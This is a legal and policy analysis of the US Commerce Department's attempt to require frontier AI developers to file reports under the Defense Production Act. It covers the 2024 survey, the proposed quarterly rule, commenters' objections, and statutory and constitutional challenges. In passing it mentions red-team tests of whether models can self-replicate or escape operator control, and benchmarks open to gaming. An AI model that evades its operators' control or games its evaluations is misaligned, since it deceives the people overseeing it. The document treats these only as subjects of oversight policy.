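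| Uranium imports, 2018–19 | Uranium producers and nuclear utilities (compulsory) | Production, purchases, effect of imports | Yes | Report, released later | Utilities opposed import limits |
| Chip shortage, 2021 | Chip makers and users (voluntary) | Inventories, orders, bottlenecks | Yes | Aggregate results | Reluctance to share customer data |
| Older-generation chips, 2024 | American companies that use chips (compulsory) | Sources of chips, reliance on China | Yes | Summary findings | No prominent challenge |

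### The minerals order of March 2025

Two months after revoking Biden's AI order, President Trump invoked the power behind it in Executive Order 14241, which he signed on 20 March 2025 and which is meant to increase American mineral production. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration's Invocation of the Defense Production Act for Mineral Production* (2025) explains that the order delegated several Title VII powers, including the authority to conduct industrial base assessments, to the head of the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that normally promotes private investment in poorer countries.

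The new delegation left the existing ones in place, so Commerce kept its authority. The order also defines minerals broadly, to include copper, potash, gold and any other material that the chair of the president's energy council adds. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could consider limiting such delegations to agencies it has named or authorized.

Trump's order delegated the power rather than using it, so it is better evidence of what he thought the power was good for than of how anyone used it. The surveys themselves are stronger evidence that both parties used it. The Reagan administration studied bearings, the Clinton administration studied AI, the Obama administration questioned the telecommunications companies, and BIS completed its study of rocket propulsion during Trump's first term. In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Department invited comments on extending the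 clearance for the whole survey program and received one comment, which was not about the surveys.

### Periodic reports and unreleased products

Companies had to complete each survey only once. The nearest thing to regular reporting on BIS's list is a series of studies of cartridge and propellant actuated devices, the small explosive charges that do jobs such as firing a pilot's ejection seat. Commerce studied this industry in 1995, 2000, 2006 and 2013, and called the last study its "Fourth Review". These studies were five to seven years apart, whereas a company reporting quarterly would have filed 20 reports between the first study and the second.

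The DPA's price controls in the 1950s also imposed continuing duties to keep records and report. Sellers had to keep continuous records of their transactions, and the burden of filing reports was heavy enough that in June 1952 Congress excused them from reporting sales below the ceiling price. But these were wartime duties that helped officials enforce price ceilings, while the AI reports did not help enforce any comparable rule.

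The subject matter of the AI reports has partial precedents too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) routinely asks about research and development and about plans for the coming year, so a question about an unreleased product is not unusual in itself. BIS has also asked about security. In its *U.S. Biomedical Industry Cyber Survey*, it sought to learn what information companies regard as critical and how they protect it from malicious cyber actors. Asking an AI developer how it protects its model weights is not very different.

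It is harder to find a precedent for reporting red-team results. None of these surveys required a company to test whether an unfinished product could help someone make a weapon, or to hand over the results of such a test. The telecommunications survey comes closest because it covered incidents, but those happened on networks already in use. A government lawyer defending quarterly safety reports would have to combine the security questions from 2011 with the continuing duties of the price control era, and then argue that the statute's wording covers the rest.

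Baker wrote in 2021 that the government could use section 705 to collect information about AI research and to forecast breakthroughs. He expected "challenge and controversy" if it did, especially once the questions went beyond traditional defense companies to commercial AI and social media firms. He advised debating the limits and safeguards before officials needed the information. BIS sent its survey to AI developers less than three years later, and Congress had not changed section 705 in the meantime.

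## How was the power applied to AI developers?

BIS first required developers of the largest AI models to answer questions on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline in Executive Order 14110. It used an existing tool, the one-time industrial base survey. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required developers to report every quarter, but Trump revoked the executive order before BIS finalized the rule.

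### The January 2024 survey

BIS sent the survey to model developers, including prospective ones. The order also covered companies that only owned large computing clusters, but they do not seem to have received the survey.

Officials described the survey in general terms. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a Stanford University event that companies would have to tell the government about models trained with a significant amount of computing power and about their safety testing. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The companies had committed to a set of categories for the tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so BIS would have had trouble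 comparing developers' results.

BIS has never disclosed which companies received the survey, how many did, or what they answered. The best public evidence about the questions comes from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade association that asked BIS to revise its questionnaire in October 2024 (SIIA, 2024). SIIA described the benchmarks that BIS collected to measure general performance as imperfect and open to gaming, and it wanted the questions about dangerous capabilities to specify the right unwanted behaviors. It also objected to a focus on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and added that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release.

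SIIA did not quote the survey, but these complaints strongly suggest that BIS asked about all four subjects. That would mean BIS asked companies how they decide whether to release a model, as well as what they had built.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the January exercise a "pilot survey" when it announced the proposed rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), but the survey was mandatory for recipients. BIS has released no public report on the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the answers affected any government decision.

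### What BIS proposed

The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register, would have added a new section, 702.7, to BIS's survey regulations. Under that section, a company would have had to write to BIS first, and BIS would have replied with questions. None of it took effect.

The duty applies to any "covered U.S. person", which includes American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (with their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. It covers a foreign developer's American subsidiary but not a foreign developer with no American entity or staff.

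A covered person has to notify BIS if it is doing either of two things, or plans to within six months:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, for any AI model;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with networking of over 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

A company may have to report before it has trained anything, because planning is enough. The first item also covers every kind of AI model, so a developer would have to give notice of a very large weather model, even though the follow-up questions would be about dual-use foundation models.

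BIS adjusted the order's interim thresholds for clusters. It raised the networking threshold from 100 gigabits per second to 300, which would exclude some clusters with slower networks. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, which could cover clusters spread over several buildings. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data would get a separate survey.

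The way a company counts operations can decide whether it has to report. The basic step in training a neural network is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. BIS specified that this step counts as two operations. A company that counted it as one would record a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 0.8 × 10^26 and conclude that it did not have to report.

The start and end of a training run are less clear. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a finished model. It did not explain whether a developer should add the computing power used for fine-tuning to the total for the original training. In its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA, a trade group for internet and technology companies, asked for an explicit list of activities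 that would not count.

The deadlines are precise, at least for the companies:

- **Notices** are due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each one identifies activities planned for the following six months.
- **Answers** to BIS's questions are due within 30 calendar days.
- **Corrections** are due within 14 calendar days if BIS finds a notice or an answer incomplete. BIS can keep sending it back until it is complete.
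- **Clarifications** are due within seven calendar days, though the company can ask for more time.
- **Affirmations** that there is nothing to report are due on the same four dates, for seven quarters after the last quarter with a reportable activity.

BIS set no deadline for sending its own questions.

Those questions "must address, but may not be limited to", four topics. Section 4.2 of the order lists three: training and its security, the model weights, and the results of red-team testing. The fourth is other information about the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models, or about activities or risks that present national security concerns. BIS attributed this topic to section 4.2 as well, although the section doesn't list it. With the extra topic and the open-ended wording, BIS could have asked about almost anything to do with a model's safety.

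None of the four topics mentions computing clusters. A firm that owned a cluster but developed no models would have had to notify BIS without knowing what questions it would then have to answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked for a fifth topic covering the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters (MIRI, 2024).

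BIS also left the order's list of topics for red-team testing out of the regulation, though it repeated the list in the explanation that accompanied the rule. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) recommended adding the list to the regulation. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, also pointed out a mistake that BIS had copied from the order. Companies had to describe what they had done "to improve performance on these red-team tests", but in a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, better performance can mean a more dangerous model.

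### A worked reporting calendar

Suppose BIS had put the rule into force at the start of 2025, and that Larkspur, the imaginary AI company from the earlier example, decided in March to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, starting on 1 August. (A run of exactly 10^26 would not have counted, since the threshold is "more than" that.) Larkspur already has a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and runs it at 40 percent of that speed. The training takes

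2 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 58 days. Larkspur has reported nothing before and plans no other large run. The dates on which BIS writes to the company are invented, and the deadlines follow from them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Larkspur decides on the run. It owes nothing until the next quarterly date. |
| 15 April | Larkspur emails its first notice, which has to include everything planned up to 15 October. |
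| 1 May | BIS sends its questions. |
| 31 May | Larkspur's answers are due. |
| 10 June | BIS tells Larkspur that its answers are incomplete. |
| 24 June | The corrected answers are due. |
| 1 July | BIS asks for a clarification. |
| 8 July | The clarification is due. |
| 15 July | Larkspur sends a second notice, because the run is still ahead. |
| 1 August | Training begins. |
| 28 September | Training ends. |
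| 15 October | Larkspur sends a third notice, covering the quarter in which it trained the model. |
| 15 January 2026 | Larkspur sends its first affirmation that it has nothing to report. |
| 15 July 2027 | Larkspur sends its seventh affirmation, and its duty ends. |

Larkspur would have been filing for 27 months because of two months of training. Most of the filings would have been short emails, but BIS could have sent new questions after each of the three notices. The October notice might not have been required. BIS wrote in its explanation of the regulation that companies would report the past quarter's activities as well as their plans, but the regulation's paragraph on timing mentions only plans. If companies had to report only plans, Larkspur could have sent its first affirmation in October and finished in April 2027.

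For the leading developers, the reporting duty would in practice have been permanent, because a company that trained a model of this size every year would never have gone seven quarters in a row with nothing to report.

The reporting schedule also means that a company could finish a training run before BIS learned of it. If Larkspur had made its decision on 16 April and started training the same day, it would have finished in mid-June, a month before its next notice.

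### How many companies, and how much work

BIS thought at most 15 companies were above its thresholds and described them as well-resourced technology companies. It said the lowest computation threshold in the order exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 survey of large models by the research group Epoch AI. METR also expected the rule to affect few organizations, "if any", at the time.

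The remark was unlikely to stay true for long, since a single cluster at the speed threshold could pass 10^26 operations in about a month. BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow, though it noted that the Secretary of Commerce would update the thresholds, which might limit the growth. Outsiders have to estimate how many models now exceed 10^26, because developers seldom disclose how much computation they used. Quarterly notices would have given the government a running count.

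BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 for each of 15 companies. Industry groups thought this was far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, wrote that each report would need input from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, evaluate and red-team them, and forecast customers' demand for computing, as well as from the lawyers for each group. CCIA wrote that BIS "vastly underestimates" the time involved. SIIA, whose members had relevant experience, said the work took considerably more time than BIS had estimated.

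None of the three offered a figure of its own. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, the work would take about 3,300 hours a year, less than two full-time employees could do. That would cost little compared with a training run above the threshold. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) likewise called compliance costs minimal relative to the cost of building such models. The Chamber's list is a stronger objection than the total hours, because many of those hours would have come from specialists whom a company could not easily replace. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but few start-ups could pay for a training run of this size.

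### What the commenters wanted changed

BIS had specifically asked for views on how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the data, and where it should set the thresholds. Nearly everyone who responded wanted the data protected. They disagreed about reporting frequency and thresholds, and some challenged BIS's legal authority.

SIIA and CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them only once. CCIA pointed out that BIS would have to read all this material every quarter. It also asked for 60 days to answer follow-up questions, twice what BIS had proposed.

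Annual reporting is a poor fit for the six-month planning window. A company that reported each January would describe its plans up to July. If it decided in February on a training run for August, BIS would not learn of it until the following January. Reporting twice a year would cover every month, although a company could still decide on a run and finish it between two reports.

AI safety groups worried about large training runs that began between reports. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepted the quarterly schedule but wanted prompt notice, for example within a business week, when a company decided on a large run that was not in its last report. It warned that companies would otherwise have an incentive to start risky runs just after reporting. It also suggested tying the interval between reports to the typical length of a large training run, so that reports would become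 more frequent if training got faster.

Other groups wanted early reports about what a model could do. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) proposed in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* that companies disclose unforeseen dual-use capabilities within a week of finding them. In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, Encode Justice, a youth movement for AI safety, cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model, which the team judged unsafe after its release. Under BIS's proposed reporting schedule, the agency might not have heard about this for two and a half months. Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask questions in the two weeks before a major release and around the start of a large training run.

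*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also favored reports outside the schedule. It suggested a voluntary channel through which company staff and outsiders could report to BIS. Chaudhry wanted a confidential channel for workers, partly in case a company's official report was misleading.

These proposals fit the risk better than a fixed reporting schedule, since a dangerous capability can appear at any time. However, they would have been harder to enforce. Anyone can check whether a company sent an email on 15 July, but whether a capability was "unforeseen" depends on what the company's researchers expected, and the company is the main source of evidence about that.

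All three industry groups asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster after reporting it once. The regulation applies to acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, which suggests that continuing to own one is not a new reportable activity. But BIS wrote that a company would keep filing for as long as it met the reporting requirements, and that it could send a simple notification if nothing had changed. CCIA wanted BIS to put the simple notification into the rule.

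The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argued for replacing computation thresholds with measures of performance. The think tank was right that computation is a crude measure, but a threshold based only on performance could not cover planned training runs, because there would be no model to test yet.

MIRI and the Center for AI Policy accepted computation as the best measure available for the time being. MIRI nevertheless set out how quickly it could go out of date. Developers can make a trained model more capable by fine-tuning it, connecting it to software tools, or letting it use more computation when it answers a question. Training methods improve as well, and MIRI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate held for the 38 months from Biden's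 order to December 2026, performance that once took 10^26 operations would now take

10^26 ÷ 2^(38/8) ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations,

about a twenty-seventh as much. A fixed threshold would miss more and more models as capable as those Biden had in mind, even as it caught a growing number of larger ones. MIRI asked for regular updates and thought BIS might have to lower the thresholds. Encode Justice proposed a review twice a year.

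Encode Justice also found a problem with the lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological data. If "primarily" means more than half, the threshold covers a model whose training data are 60 percent biological but not one at 40 percent. If the second model has twice as much training data overall, however, it was trained on more biological data than the first (80 units compared with 60). BIS could have fixed this by setting a threshold for the total amount of biological data, though Encode Justice conceded that such a threshold would quickly become outdated as model designs improved.

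SIIA and CCIA asked BIS to make companies count operations the same way, using principles drawn up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. SIIA said the members had agreed on these principles after BIS issued its January survey. Two companies that count differently can reach opposite conclusions about whether they must report, and BIS had already settled how to count a multiplication followed by an addition, so this was probably the easiest request for it to grant.

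SIIA warned that too many questions would overwhelm BIS with data, and wanted it to ask only for what national security required. It also wanted developers to have room to explain their answers, because some safeguards may be in the product built around a model rather than in the model itself. Safety groups mostly wanted BIS to ask for more. METR suggested particular benchmarks, and studies comparing how well people plan a biological attack with and without an AI model's help. Chaudhry wanted raw red-team data, including outliers, because an average can hide an important result. He also asked for anonymized profiles of the testers, so that BIS could see whether a reassuring result came from an expert or from someone with a financial stake in the model.

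BIS planned to ask who owned and possessed a model's weights. The Center for Data Innovation said that for an open-source model developed by many contributors across borders, there may be no clear answer and no contributor equipped to prepare one.

### The unfinished rule

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order 101 days later, and it does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal. FR Tracker, a third-party index of federal rulemaking, lists the September 2024 proposal as the only Federal Register document in Docket No. 240905-0231.

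The survey regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also suggest that the proposed rule was never adopted. The proposal would have added Executive Order 14110 to the legal authorities listed at the start of Part 702, but the copy on the BIS website still cites only the DPA and Obama's 2012 order. No AI company ever had to send a quarterly notice, and BIS never had to decide which of the commenters' changes to accept.

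## Does the statute's wording cover AI safety reports?

President Biden's order cited the DPA as a whole and gave no legal reasoning. BIS gave none until it proposed its reporting rule, more than seven months after the mandatory survey. Few lawyers doubt that section 705 lets BIS ask AI companies what they could supply to the military. Lawyers disagree about whether BIS can also ask what those companies have learned about the dangers of their models, and whether it can keep asking every quarter.

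### The government's argument

In the Federal Register, BIS reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Companies that supply the military already use AI to make aircraft and missile launchers more accurate, to remove noise from satellite and radar signals, and to speed up cyber defense. Dual-use foundation models could improve all of these products. Other countries are working to build the models into their own defense equipment, so American manufacturers will have to do the same.
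2. The government must therefore be ready to make sure that American models are available to those manufacturers. To decide whether it needs to act, it has to know how many companies are developing such models, plan to, or own the hardware to do so, and what the models are like.
3. An unpredictable model can cause accidents, and a hostile actor may be able to disable or manipulate a poorly protected one. Before the defense industry relies on a model, the government needs to know how the developer trained, tested and secured it.
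4. Foreign adversaries and terrorists may use the models to develop weapons. The government has to prepare the defense industry for this, so it needs to know which dangerous capabilities developers have found.

BIS concluded that it had to conduct an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry. It also relied on a finding near the start of the DPA about how international competitiveness affects the industrial base's ability to support national defense. The finding supports BIS's case by connecting defense to civilian industry. A laboratory that has never sold anything to the Pentagon could still belong in a study of industrial capability if American manufacturers would fall behind without its models. But a finding grants no power by itself, and BIS could use this one to justify surveying almost anyone, because nearly every large industry affects competitiveness. The agency's past studies of footwear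 and textiles suggest that it has long read its power about that broadly.

BIS had little evidence that defense manufacturers would need models of this size. It cited six web pages from technology and defense companies, including Shield AI's announcement that its software had piloted a sixth type of aircraft. BIS also believed that virtually every model in use fell below its reporting threshold, so these products almost certainly ran on much smaller systems. The claim about foundation models was a forecast, but it has held up well. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

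Under the argument about reliability, BIS would be doing something close to its ordinary surveys. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a section 705 survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on additive manufacturing, or 3D printing. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), they want to know why it costs so much and takes so long to qualify printed parts, or prove them fit for military use. If BIS can study how manufacturers prove that a part is sound, it can presumably study how AI developers find out whether a model is reliable. The AI reports would go further, though, by giving BIS the test results themselves.

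The argument about adversaries is the weakest. BIS tied it to the DPA by writing that the information would show whether the government needed to invest in the defense industrial base, including to counteract any dangerous capabilities developers found. This makes some sense. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the government might want to pay for more vaccine production, and Title III allows that sort of spending. But it is an odd way to study an industry, because BIS would be asking AI developers what harm others could do with their products in order to learn what vaccine makers should produce.

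### Which questions fit a study of industrial capability?

| Subject of the questions | Use in a study of industrial capability | Difficulty | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters | Measures how many large models the country could train, much as machine tools measure a factory's capacity | Few | Close |
| Planned training runs | Shows which models manufacturers could use in the near future | BIS normally asks for a forecast once, not every quarter | Close |
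| Ownership of model weights | Shows who controls the supply, including any foreign owner | Open-source models may have no clear owner | Close |
| Security of model weights | Shows whether a military customer can rely on the model and whether a rival country could steal it | Officials could also use the answers to police security practices | Fairly close |
| Red-team results on software vulnerabilities | Shows whether a model could help with cyber defense, which contractors sell to the government | The tests measure skill at attacking | Moderate |
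| Red-team results on self-replication | Shows whether a model stays under its operator's control | BIS justified the question mainly by the threat from adversaries | Moderate |
| Red-team results on biological weapons | Helps the government decide whether to pay for vaccines or detectors | The tests measure what a malicious user could do, not what the developer can supply | Weak |
| Other information on safety or national security risks | Depends on the question | BIS set almost no limit on the subject | Unclear until BIS asks |

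The statute's wording fits the questions less well as they move from what a developer can make to what a stranger could do with it. BIS could improve the fit by arguing that a defense contractor needs to know everything important about a component before installing it. For example, a contractor that builds a language model into software used by thousands of military employees would want to know whether the model explains how to grow anthrax, since one of those employees might ask. This is a respectable argument for the biological question, but BIS did not make it and discussed biological weapons only as a threat from outsiders.

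A company could exploit this weakness by answering the questions about computing power and security but refusing to hand over its biological test results. The government would then have to defend its hardest case first, and a court could reject that question without ruling against the rest of the survey.

### The case against, and how the text answers it

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a Mercatus Center brief by a Yale law student, gives the fullest version of the contrary reading. Information gathered under the DPA must serve the "enforcement or the administration" of the act. Mehra takes this to mean that the president's questions must help ensure that critical goods and services are available for national defense. She says presidents have used the act to address shortages of tangible goods such as minerals, masks and vaccines. She argues that AI is not in short supply, putting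 the industry's revenue at more than $214 billion in the year after the order, and that the reports would mostly have helped officials design future regulation.

The sentence on industry studies, which Congress added in 2003, answers much of this. It covers studies of what industry is *capable* of, and such a study can find that there is no shortage. If BIS could study an industry only during a shortage, it would have to know that the shortage existed before it began the study. The act also covers more than tangible goods. Mehra acknowledges that its definition of critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems, and Rozenshtein points out that its definition of services includes the development of critical technology.

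Mehra also treats aims from other parts of the order as aims of the reporting duties. She quotes passages about labeling AI-generated content, discrimination and the displacement of workers, which come from the general statements of purpose and policy at the start. Section 4.2 has its own, narrower statement of purpose, which mentions national defense and critical infrastructure. Her objection would be much stronger against an order that used the DPA to investigate bias in hiring software than it is against Biden's.

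Mehra's argument is stronger when she calls for a real connection between the reports and the act. She relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 case about President Clinton's attempt to stop federal contractors from permanently replacing workers on strike. Clinton had used a procurement statute with wording nearly as broad as section 705's. Mehra reads the case as requiring a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the purposes of the statute it relies on.

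But the appeals court struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with federal labor law, not because the nexus was missing. The court had developed the nexus test in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), when it upheld President Carter's wage and price standards for contractors. The test is not very demanding, since an anti-inflation policy passed it. BIS's argument about reliable models for the defense industry would probably pass too, though the biological question might not.

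#### A study that never ends

The proposed rule also fits poorly with the word "studies", because a study normally has a subject, a method and an end, and the rule had no end date. BIS gave it the heading "Special requirements for on-going reporting". It is also hard to see how anyone could define the scope of such an inquiry in advance, as section 705 requires, when BIS had not yet written the questions or limited them to the listed topics.

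*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, an Institute for Law & AI memo by Bullock et al. (2024), also describes earlier surveys as snapshots of an industry at a particular time and calls the indefinite duration of the AI reports unusual.

The government has a good reply, because the opening sentence of section 705 lets the president impose continuing reporting and record-keeping duties by regulation. A critic could answer that this sentence concerns the administration of the act, and that the sentence on studies does not mention continuing reports. On that reading, neither sentence would let the government require regular reports for an industry study.

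This answer separates the two sentences too sharply. Under the second sentence, as it appears in the U.S. Code, "the authority of the President under this section" includes obtaining information for industry studies. The natural reading is that the president can use every method in the first sentence for the purpose in the second. If so, BIS could require regular reports by regulation as long as it used them to study the industry, for example by publishing or circulating an updated assessment every year. The requirement would be hard to defend if BIS collected reports for years and never produced a study. BIS also has a practical reason to collect reports repeatedly, because the AI industry changes so quickly that an assessment goes out of date within months.

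#### Safety as a different purpose

The last and most serious part of the contrary reading is that BIS really wanted to oversee the safety of AI models, not study industrial capability. On this view, it had no statute for safety oversight and described the job as an industry study. The words "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in the order's title make this easy to believe, as does a sentence in BIS's request for comments. BIS explained there that quarterly reports would give the government "timely information on the safety and security of large AI models and computing clusters", without mentioning the industrial base.

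A challenger could cite *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the same department. The Commerce Secretary planned to ask about citizenship on the census, and the department said it wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The department had broad power to choose census questions, but the Court found its stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. So an agency with broad power to ask questions can still lose if it gives a false reason for asking them.

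The AI case is different because BIS had no need to hide its interest in safety. A manufacturer cannot use a model that fails unpredictably, so safety is part of what makes a model useful for defense. Section 705 also does not require that the DPA be officials' only reason for wanting information. BIS had already used one survey of uranium producers for both the DPA and a tariff investigation. The problem is greatest where the only plausible reason for a question lies outside the act. Most of the AI questions have a plausible reason within it, and those about biological tests at least arguably do.

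### How much deference would BIS get?

For 40 years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. This rule, known as *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case, would have been very useful to BIS. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, less than three months before BIS published its proposal. Courts must now use their own judgment to decide what a statute means.

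Under the decision, Congress can still give an agency discretion, and the Court gave the word "appropriate" as an example of wording that does so. Section 705 uses the phrase "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", which is about as clear a grant of discretion as Congress writes. When a statute grants discretion, judges decide how far it extends and check that the agency reasoned sensibly within it.

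A judge reviewing an AI reporting requirement would decide, without deferring to BIS, whether a permanent reporting system can count as an industry study and whether safety oversight is part of administering the DPA. If the judge sided with BIS on both questions, the agency would get much more freedom over the details, such as whether a study needs test results as well as a description of the tests.

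Under *Loper Bright*, an agency's interpretation can still help persuade a court, especially if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since. The Court cited a 1944 case in which it had rejected the wartime Price Administrator's view of what counted as a public utility, partly because that view had not settled into regular practice. BIS has decades of consistent practice behind its one-time surveys of industrial capability, but none behind quarterly safety reports, which it first proposed 74 years after Congress passed the DPA.

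The DPA is unusual in that section 709 exempts its regulations from the rulemaking chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies act and how courts review them. Section 709 instead requires a comment period of at least 30 days, and BIS allowed exactly 30. But the exemption does not cover the separate chapter on judicial review, which is the basis for the *Loper Bright* decision.

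The government might instead argue that courts should not review the reporting requirement at all. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review how a president uses discretion that a statute leaves to him. That holding probably would not protect the AI reporting requirement, because BIS, not the president, would write the questions, and a company would argue that the statute did not allow them. The appeals court in *Reich* was willing to hear that kind of claim even against a president's own order.

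### Major questions after the tariff ruling

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to have clearly authorized any power of great economic or political importance that the executive branch claims under an old or vague statute. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine against a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt and a vaccine requirement for 84 million Americans. Mehra thought a court might apply it to the AI order, although as of January 2025 courts had mostly applied it to agencies rather than presidents.

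Three justices have since applied the major questions doctrine to a president's use of emergency powers. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had relied mainly on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the Act. All six justices in the majority agreed that these words, ordinarily read, do not include a power to tax.

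Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. They rejected exceptions for emergency statutes and, at least for tariffs, for foreign affairs. The other three in the majority, Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary. The ruling on tariffs is binding, but what Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett wrote about major questions is not.

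The majority's method of reading the emergency act in the tariff case helps the government in an AI reporting case. The Court went through the act's list of powers and found no mention of tariffs or duties. A judge who read section 705 the same way would find both "information" and "reports". The remaining doubt is about the purposes for which the government may require reports, and the tariff case offers little guidance on that.

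The doctrine itself could help a company more, because Roberts treated a lack of precedent as a warning sign. No president had used the emergency act for tariffs in its half century. Similarly, nobody before Biden had used section 705 for regular AI safety reports. Mehra would add that AI is politically important, as the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024 suggest. She also expected compliance to be costly, though she had no figures.

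The likely cost of the reports is tiny by the standards of these cases. Even if companies spent ten times the 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated, at an assumed $500 an hour, the bill would be

5,000 × 10 × $500 = $25 million a year.

One of the earlier major questions cases Roberts lists concerned a federal ban on evictions, with nearly $50 billion at stake. That is 2,000 times as much. The tariffs involved trillions of dollars.

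A duty to answer questions also leaves companies free to build and sell what they like. The doctrine would become a much greater threat if officials began using the reports to decide which models a company could release, because BIS would then be claiming control over an important industry based on a power to collect information.

### Constitutional limits

Even if section 705 covers the reports, the Constitution limits how the government can demand them. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but courts apply it fairly loosely when an agency demands business information. The main case is *United States v. Morton Salt*, decided in February 1950, seven months before Congress passed the DPA. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report on their compliance with an earlier order against them. Writing for the Supreme Court, Justice Robert Jackson upheld the demand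 and set three conditions: the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

Specific questions about clusters, training and security would easily be definite and relevant enough. Questions in the "other information" category might not be, depending on what BIS asked. Whether the inquiry is within the agency's authority depends on the wording of section 705, so the Fourth Amendment adds little for a company that has already lost on the statute.

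Jackson also wrote that agencies could demand information out of "nothing more than official curiosity", but he was describing agencies that enforce the law. The Federal Trade Commission had an order to enforce against the salt producers. BIS had no safety rule to enforce against AI developers, so it would have to rely on its power to study industries. Inspecting a data center would need more justification than sending a questionnaire. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court generally required a warrant for workplace safety inspections when the owner refused entry.

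The First Amendment question is less settled. The amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it, but courts usually accept a duty to report plain facts to a regulator. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment firm's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the report would go to the Commission and not the public. Most of the AI questions are similar because they concern plain facts, such as the location of a cluster or a model's score on a test.

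Questions that call for an opinion are legally riskier. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a month before BIS published its proposal, the Ninth Circuit ruled that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful content, even though the state would keep the reports confidential. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. If BIS asked those companies whether their models present a national security concern, they could cite this ruling to object.

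BIS would have a decent answer. California wanted businesses to judge the harm that words and pictures might do to children, which is close to asking them to censor. BIS mostly wanted the results of tests that companies had already run. Preventing biological attacks is also about as strong an interest as a government can have. BIS could reduce its legal risk by asking for data and leaving the judgments to its own experts.

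Rozenshtein considers it unsettled whether a developer's choices in training a model are protected speech. He was discussing an order to retrain Anthropic's model without its safeguards, which would interfere with those choices directly, whereas a reporting duty does not change the model.

### What lawyers have concluded

Lawyers who have studied the question agree more than the public argument might suggest. *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster published shortly after Biden signed the order, identified the main issue as whether the disclosures fell within what the DPA means by national defense, but did not resolve it. In July 2024, the Institute for Law & AI called two popular objections "legally dubious": that the act is about production rather than restriction, and that AI presents no national emergency. But it considered the use of section 705 aggressive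 for peacetime and thought it raised troubling questions about executive overreach. It declined to estimate the chances of a lawsuit because too much would depend on how the government implemented the reporting requirement.

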